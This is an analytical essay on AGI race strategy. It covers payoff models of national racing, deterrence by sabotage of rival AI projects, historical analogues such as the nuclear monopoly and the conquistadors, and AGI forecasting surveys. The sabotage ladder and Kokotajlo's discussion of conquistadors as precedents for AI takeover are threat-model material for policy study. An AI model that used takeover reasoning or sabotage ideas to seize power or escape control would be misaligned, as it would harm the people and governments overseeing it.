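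Suppose *B* is 20, *c* is 10 and *x* is 0.2. The table shows what a country can expect to receive when the prize for being first is 100 and when it is 40. "Waiting" means keeping to the baseline pace.

| Prize and choice | Rival waits | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of 100, wait | 60 | 26 |
| Prize of 100, accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| Prize of 40, wait | 30 | 14 |
| Prize of 40, accelerate | 26 | 20 |

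With a prize of 100, accelerating pays better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 40, a country whose rival waits does better by waiting too, so neither has a reason to break away. In general, racing is the better choice regardless of the rival when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

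In this example the switch comes at a prize of about 53.

The smaller prize makes waiting possible but does not guarantee it. If a country expects its rival to accelerate, it still prefers to accelerate, because it will incur the cost *c* whatever it does. It should wait only if it is more than 60% sure that the rival will wait when the prize is 40, or more than 30% sure when the prize is 30. Two countries that would both rather wait could therefore race because neither trusts the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

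The need for trust comes from the RAND report's assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which the report lists among its limitations. If the harm were 20 when both accelerate, a country with a prize of 40 would get 10 by joining the race and 14 by staying out. It would then wait whatever its rival did.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. With a prize of 100, a country that accelerates while its rival waits gains an extra 14 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, waiting has to earn 14 more per round than accelerating to offset that gain. If the chance is 10%, about 1.6 more per round is enough. Restraint therefore becomes harder when people think AGI is near. It also depends on careful development earning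 more than haste before AGI arrives, and for a company competing for customers, haste may well earn more.

### The suicide region

In the RAND model, a large enough catastrophe gives both countries a reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a race that is already under way. Two players are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the second mover gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are

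- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions. Suppose that *I* is 1, *π* is 0.8, *D* is 10, *V* is 2 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower 2, so each player would rather lead. If *D* is 100, the expected losses are 19.4 and 20, and leading is still better by the same 0.6.

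Tan calls the range of values in which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.25, above which leading beats following, to 3.75, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. A larger *D*, meaning a worse catastrophe, widens the region because it raises the upper limit but not the lower one.

Tan sets *S* close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner complete dominance. If the second mover gets more, the region changes as follows:

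| Second mover's share *S* | Leading beats following above | Deployment is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

Giving the second mover a 20% share moves the region to higher values but does not make it smaller. The region disappears only when the share reaches 40%, or about 49% if *D* were 100. Stolen model weights and rivals' nuclear weapons are reasons to think that the second mover would get something, but in this model a modest share would not eliminate the region.

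A more important assumption is that someone will deploy, since the follower's payoff is what a player gets if the rival does. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back too, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. With *V* at 2, no share for the follower and *D* at 10, waiting becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival holds back is above 30%. With *D* at 100, a chance above 3% is enough. The size of the disaster then does deter players from deploying, as in the RAND model. Tan's conclusion holds for players who are practically certain that someone will deploy, but much less well for players who have some doubt.

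Tan also considers players who each think their own AGI would be safer than the rival's. This adds *D* × (*π*self − *π*rival) to the incentive to lead. If a player gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's 70%, and *D* is 10, the extra term is 1, which covers the cost of deployment. The player would want to deploy first even if the AGI were worth almost nothing to it. The more it fears a disaster, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan therefore expects a limited AI accident to do little to slow the race, unless governments respond by changing the payoffs.

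Tan proposes two such changes. A developer could put up a large deposit and lose it if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate, or the players could agree in advance to share the winnings. For a global catastrophe, the deposit would have to be twice *D*. He concedes that nobody could pay that much, though a smaller deposit would still help.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A plain-language version of Tan's argument, written for the Lowy Institute, dismisses the hope that deterrence will save anyone. But Tan's players can only deploy or wait, and cannot stop each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses on what happens if states can. It argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence whether the bid succeeds or fails. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control,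 the AI threatens everyone. The paper argues that other states will therefore sabotage the project before it gets that far, and that a state that expects this has less reason to try. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

They describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
2. covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often
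3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make clear to one another how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest that states formally agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

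In the RAND example, with a prize of 100, a country gains 14 more by accelerating than by waiting if its rival waits. If accelerating carried a 25% chance of sabotage, and sabotage meant a loss of 60, the expected loss of 15 would outweigh that gain and deter the country. It is much less clear whether such a threat is believable.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter rivals from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts this would work, drawing on an earlier critique he co-wrote, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack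 could block it. He also argues that MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to retaliate.

The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against physical attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary because a few hackers or insiders could ruin a single training run. They point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. But this also weakens covert sabotage as a deterrent, because a developer whose run fails may never learn that anyone attacked it and so has no reason to change course. It might also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate.

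### A red line that nobody can see

Deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise, so that the state making the threat knows when to act and the state receiving it knows what to avoid. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on states observing one another's progress, which is harder than its proponents admit.

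Suppose that a project becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, and that foreign intelligence services can estimate its capability only to within 20 points either way. To be certain of acting in time, a state must attack when its estimate reaches 80, because the true figure might already be 100. But the true figure might also be 60, in which case the state would have attacked a project that was not yet dangerous. To be certain of avoiding that mistake, it must wait until its estimate reaches 120, when the true figure might be 140, so no trigger rules out both attacking too early and attacking too late.

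Reports on a rival's capability become outdated sooner when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months, a three-month-old report understates it by a factor of about 1.7. If it doubles every month, the factor is 8. An intelligence service would therefore know least about a rival's project when progress was accelerating rapidly, which is what it would most want to detect.

Mistaken attacks also weaken the threat of sabotage. Suppose a country in the RAND example faces a 25% chance of sabotage if it accelerates, and a 10% chance even if it waits, because its rival may misjudge what it is doing. Accelerating then adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 9. The country stands to gain 14, so the threat no longer deters it. Rehman and colleagues fear that the same ambiguity about what a rival is doing would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with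 each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer with their ladder of escalating responses, since a state that is unsure can start with a mild step such as slowing a rival's training run. Doing this by mistake does far less harm than a mistaken missile strike. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre and report whether it is creating dangerous new models, without revealing its secrets. States could instead set a threshold for something easier to see, such as the number of chips in one place, though they would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved.

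Inspections have drawbacks too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, close rivals take more risks when they know exactly how close they are. Tan expects verification to calm both sides while AGI is a long way off, but to set off a sprint once one side sees that the other is almost there. The papers by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, consider whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. The two are hard to tell apart when neither side can see the threshold for AGI.

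Mazarr replies that there may be no threshold to see. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would offer total dominance or justify a war. That would remove much of the motive for an early attack. But he accepts that beliefs matter as much as reality, and leaders who expected a sudden leap could still act on that expectation.

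### Making second place bearable

A state could also reduce the danger by making sure it could survive coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. (Mueller also took part in the RAND critique of MAIM.) They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the United States. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these change. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

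In the RAND model, this amounts to raising *B*. With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10, *B* would have to rise from 20 to about 67 before waiting became stable, which is a large increase to expect from better defences. Jackson (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are resilient. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also relies on resilience, and adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

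These proposals conflict with MAIM. Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and harden AI facilities so that a first strike can't destroy them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable. If both countries believe that second place is survivable, hardened data centres should make both safer. But if one still expects the winner to take everything, it may see its rival's hardening as preparation for a bid that it will soon be unable to stop, and attack before then.

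Each government's beliefs about the prize therefore matter, and they may differ. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, finds in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be. Mazarr likewise says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

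Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries value the prize equally. If the United States valued it at 100 and China at 40, with the other numbers unchanged, the United States would accelerate whatever China did. China would have been content to wait, but if the United States accelerates, China gets 20 by racing and 14 by waiting, so it would race too. An American belief in a winner could therefore start a race that China would not have started.

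CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence at a reasonable cost. It divides the competition between two rival countries into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. If nobody can observe AGI's arrival, these phases could be hard to tell apart, and governments would not know which choices they faced.

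The report recommends that the United States put AGI on the agenda of its talks with China, which the two countries' leaders agreed to set up in May 2026, and track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. It also recommends running an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from building AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. If the United States could copy a Chinese AGI, it would have less to fear from coming second and so less reason to race. Plans to stop the Chinese project could give China more reason to race, because its officials would have to judge whether the exercise was preparation for a real operation.

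## What history shows about thresholds and first holders

Twelve years before the first atomic bombs, the world's leading expert on the atom dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from it. The United States was then the only country with the bomb for four years, while its officials guessed when the Soviet Union would catch up and debated how to use their advantage. People who write about AGI draw on this history, and on earlier inventions and conquests, to argue about how much warning there will be and how much power the first holder will have.

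### What experts said shortly before

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". According to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases particles that can split others. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, the same threshold as for *k* in Good's argument. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility". Three years later, Fermi led the experiment that started the first one, in a pile of uranium bricks in a Chicago squash court. Wilbur Wright is supposed to have told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

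The evidence for these stories is weaker than their fame suggests. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, reviewed them from the footnotes in Ord's book rather than the original documents. Wright's prediction comes from a 1908 speech, seven years after the conversation. He may have misremembered it, improved the story, or only been venting his frustration in 1901. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable even though the event happened. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. When Szilard had his idea, and how much of the problem he had solved, is subject to some debate.

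Some readers thought Aird was too lenient. One pointed out that when an expert says "remote" but privately means ten percent, listeners are misled as badly as they would be by a wrong forecast. Another argued that if Rutherford's dismissal led directly to the discovery, technology looks even less predictable.

### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses these cases to argue that nobody should wait for a clear sign that AGI is near. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students complete a questionnaire as smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did not react, even when they began to cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

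Yudkowsky thinks the students worried more about looking foolish than about wasting effort. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it removes this worry because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects many signs that AGI is approaching but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to dispute what a given advance means. Some people once thought, for example, that a computer would need to be well on the way to AGI to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, they mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

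The historical cases also suggest that an invention two years away can look the same to experts as one fifty years away, because in both situations they do not yet see how to do it. If so, their pessimism is only weak evidence that the invention is far off. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an invention is less than three years away. If experts would say "decades" 90% of the time when it is far off and 80% of the time when it is near, hearing this should lower the estimate only to about 9%.

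Yudkowsky adds that the date of an invention depends on the people who know the most, and everyone else knows less. Most of the world learned about the atomic bomb from the news of Hiroshima. Harry Truman did not know about the project while he was vice president, and most of the people working on it did not know its purpose. But Aird notes that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had nuclear programmes, and that Soviet leaders knew about the American one. A rival government may therefore get a warning that the public does not. Aird also thought in 2020 that AI research was far more open than the wartime nuclear projects had been.

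Aird's main objection is to how people choose such examples. Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all draw on the same few cases, probably because they had read one another or had looked for forecasts that failed. If experts had made 1,000 forecasts and been right 99% of the time, there would still be ten failures to write about. The cases prove that leading experts can be badly wrong, but they don't show how often they are.

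The argument is also mainly about when inventions arrive. Some people foresaw flight and nuclear weapons in general terms long before anyone could say when they would arrive. Yudkowsky himself thinks people can sometimes say useful things about an invention's consequences, even though they can rarely predict its timing more than a year or two ahead.

### How often technology jumps

A more systematic approach is to measure how far inventions departed from the trend before them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did this for trends ranging from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The group measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. For example, if the record length for bridges had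 been growing by a metre a year, a new bridge 120 metres longer than the last record would be a jump of about 120 years.

The group classed jumps of more than 100 years as large and jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate. Grace also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 32% of the trends contained at least one. That percentage is at most an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. Discover magazine reported that they were offering $50 to $500 for strong examples. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, a trend would have about a 2% chance of one in any twenty-year period, though most of the jumps the group found happened after 1800.

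Nuclear weapons were among the clearest cases of a sudden jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If explosives had kept doubling in power every 500 years, reaching that level would have taken about 5,600 years, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the figure at about 7,000. But the group found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. An invention can be a huge jump by one measure and no clear jump by another, and this may apply to AGI too.

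Grace suggests several reasons for the suddenness. Nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, and they do not work below a critical mass. By the time physicists realised they were possible, it was already worth spending enormous sums on them, and the American project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. One participant in a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* warned against attributing the suddenness entirely to physics, since producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the achievement. Another participant disagreed.

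Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. The first intercontinental missile brought a similar jump in 1957. Grace thinks people could have predicted that jump, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and a missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. AGI might likewise seem to arrive suddenly if steady progress made AI systems able to work without human help.

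A large jump does not always bring an advantage. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. But the shells carried a small payload, and the gun was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. An important advance can also occur without a jump. Grace found none in the treatment of syphilis when penicillin arrived.

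Ship sizes also provide a small example of a mathematical singularity. The Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve, compared with about 400 years ahead of a steadier trend. Growth then stalled, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

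### The American nuclear monopoly

After 1945 the American government tried to predict when its lead would end. The Office of Reports and Estimates, which soon became part of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), issued several forecasts of the first Soviet bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them:

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
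|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts. The analysts had become more precise but less accurate. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called their earliest dates only "remotely possible", and even those were too late.

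Their main mistake was about uranium. The United States and Britain had gained control of most of the world's rich ore, which was at least half uranium by weight. Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2%. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys and did not know that the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay by the writer Gwern, describes the general form of this error, in which pessimistic forecasters fix on one way something could happen and find an obstacle to it, even though any other way would do.

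The analysts also had evidence that should have changed their minds. From late 1946, a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that the Soviet Union might be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts rejected that figure because it exceeded what the known reserves could support.

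They had also used the American project as a guide to how long a Soviet one would take. But the Soviet Union had help the Americans had lacked, including German scientists, published information and spies. Peter Lobner writes in an account of the CIA's later assessments that the first Soviet device may have been very similar to the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet scientists also knew for certain that a bomb would work, an advantage that Steury calls incalculable. The second developer of AGI would likewise know that AGI can be built, even if the first kept every technical detail secret.

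Recognising the Soviet success was much easier than predicting it. The Soviet government did not announce the test, but the United States detected signs of the explosion, and the White House announced it on 23 September. According to History News Network, this shocked the Soviets, who had not known that the Americans could detect a test. A company that finished training an AGI would leave no comparable trace in the atmosphere for others to detect.

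### Why the United States did not use its monopoly

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes several Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb or could use one. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated preventive nuclear war in a classified memo. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy you has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force is self-defence. In 1947 a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini Island recommended preparing to strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, forwarded its report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked for his attention.

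Truman rejected preventive war. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post. *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that the most important reason for American restraint was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war. It also mentions the diplomat George Kennan, who believed that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. This weakened the comparison with Hitler, whom people wished someone had attacked in the 1930s.

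The monopoly also gave the United States less power than it might seem. The country had few bombs in the early years and limited means of delivering them. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, considered atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. It concluded that they would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. Meanwhile, Soviet forces could have overrun much of Western Europe. The mistaken forecasts may also have encouraged patience, since an official who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had less reason to act in 1948.

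The other proposal was to put nuclear technology under international control. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in 1946. Military History Online takes the cynical view that the Americans expected to lose their monopoly within five years and that the plan would have kept the United States the only nuclear power. The Soviet Union refused to accept the plan until the United States destroyed its existing bombs, and the United States would not do that first. Even if both governments had sincerely wanted international control, each would have had to trust the other during the transition. A first holder of AGI that offered to share control later would face the same suspicion.

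After the Soviet test ended the American lead, Truman ordered a review of American policy. The review called for much higher military spending and faster work on the hydrogen bomb, which helped start the next arms race.

AGI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could shorten or extend the first holder's lead. Spies could give the Soviet Union a design, but it still had to mine uranium and build reactors before it had a bomb. Stolen weights would be a finished system, so an AGI lead could be much shorter than four years. But an AGI, unlike a bomb, could do research to improve its own design, which might widen its holder's lead. The holder could also gain a great deal without attacking anyone, so a moral aversion to starting a war might restrain it less.

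### The conquistadors

The nuclear monopoly is an example of a large technological lead that did not bring dominance. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo describes three cases in which he thinks modest advantages did bring it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within roughly two years he and his allies had captured the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

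Kokotajlo was arguing against the idea that a group needs more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. The Spanish had horses, steel armour and guns, but these did not make them invincible, and some of Afonso's opponents had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He attributes much of the difference to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. Above all, they found allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Many of these warriors hated Aztec rule, and the Spanish later betrayed them.

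Matthew Barnett objected in the comments that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and it devastated the Aztecs during Cortés's campaign. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology similar to that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, and Europeans needed quinine to survive malaria.

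Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that Cortés had already captured the emperor and won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. He added that if a small force conquers a region 10,000 times its size, and disease kills 90% of the people there, the force has still conquered one 1,000 times its size. Barnett objected that losing nine-tenths of its people makes a society more than ten times weaker, because leaders die, survivors care for the sick, nobody tends the crops, and the society may no longer be able to organise a defence. Kokotajlo answered that the early death toll was probably closer to half.

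Kokotajlo at first said that such conquests happen "in times of chaos", but he withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories. In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso's case best supports Kokotajlo on disease, but it is also the most limited conquest, since Afonso took ports rather than empires. Before the nineteenth century, Europeans in Asia generally had to defer to powerful states and cooperate with local rulers. Kokotajlo also chose the three cases for their success, so they have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's failed forecasts. He answers that there were no other empires of that size in the Americas and no second Indian Ocean where the same methods could have failed, but Africa is a possible counterexample.

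If the decisive Spanish advantage was skill rather than equipment, the Aztecs could not have matched it by copying Spanish guns. An AGI's skill would be part of the system, so a rival that stole the weights would get the skill too. Modern governments also know much more about their rivals than the Aztecs knew about Spain, and some could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Britain's slow lead

Britain was the first country to industrialise, but it did not cross a threshold at any single moment. Its lead also does little to explain how European dominance began. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* points out that Europeans already controlled 35% of the globe in 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe.

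Industrial technology later helped Europeans conquer other regions, including much of Africa. But Britain did not end up ruling the other countries that industrialised. They could learn from British machines and methods, build their own factories and arm themselves with what those factories made. They had decades to do this. The much faster transition that Christiano predicts for advanced AI would leave followers only months or a few years, if imitation speeds up as much as invention. Imitation may not speed up that much for anything that requires new factories or power stations.

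### When a lead became dominance

In all these cases, the result depended on whether rivals could respond before the leader had finished. The Aztecs could not learn to make guns and steel in two years, especially during an epidemic. The Soviet Union had four years, large armies in Europe and spies in the American project. The countries that followed Britain had even longer. Divisions among the people under attack also mattered. Cortés could recruit the Aztecs' enemies, whereas the Harmon Report warned that atomic attacks might bring the Soviet population together.

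The leader also had to be willing to use its advantage, and others on its own side had to be unable or unwilling to stop it. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and when the Spanish governor sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Anderson, by contrast, lost his job merely for recommending a war. If the United States had given control of its bombs to someone like Cortés, the same technological lead might have led to a very different outcome.

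A stolen AGI is of little use without chips and power stations, so the holder's strongest rivals might catch up while many weaker countries could not. The holder and those rivals could then gain lasting power over the rest, much as the industrial powers did in the nineteenth century.

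## What forecasts, surveys and exercises have shown

Researchers cannot learn from history when the first AGI might arrive or how a present-day government would react to it, so they ask people what they expect. They survey AI specialists and recruit superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions. They also write scenarios and run exercises in which officials act out a crisis.

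### Current dates for AGI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most of these respondents were fairly new to the field.

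Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the forecasters' dates, and the project's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

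| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues), 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
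| AI Digest respondents (Epoch AI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 |
| Eli Lifland (AI Futures Project), early 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Early 2030s |

The researchers' two dates come from the same survey, so the gap between them comes from the wording. The AI Digest's respondents considered the same kind of machine as the researchers but expected it 17 years sooner, so it also matters who answers. Part of that gap may be due to timing. AI Impacts' fourth survey, with answers from December 2024, gave a date of 2042, still twelve years later than the AI Digest's.

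The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. On that assumption, the chance that it arrives is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

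Panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would say that AGI exists, which could be years after someone builds it if the threshold is hard to recognise. The definition of AGI also varies within the Forecasting Research Institute's article, where the main text requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional but a footnote requires it to beat the top human performance.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same panel's earlier forecasts across all its questions. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the range of dates would still be wide even if the experts agreed with each other. The great majority of the forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

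### How past forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks. It had 169 participants (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts by the institute's count. One question was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. According to the institute, experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

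One such miss is weak evidence, since some unlikely events will happen among thousands of forecasts. But the institute's newer panel has also underestimated AI's abilities. It forecast a top score of 14% for 2026 on one hard coding benchmark, and AI systems have already reached 33%.

In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

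The experts' longer forecast fits poorly with their shorter one. In the shorter forecast, the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, which means it doubles every seven months. But the median expert expected it to reach eight hours only in 2030, which would mean a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered each question without checking it against the other.

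The AI Digest's respondents made errors in both directions. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Difficult mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer-use tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
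| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and worse on events outside the laboratory. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from when predicting real-world effects.

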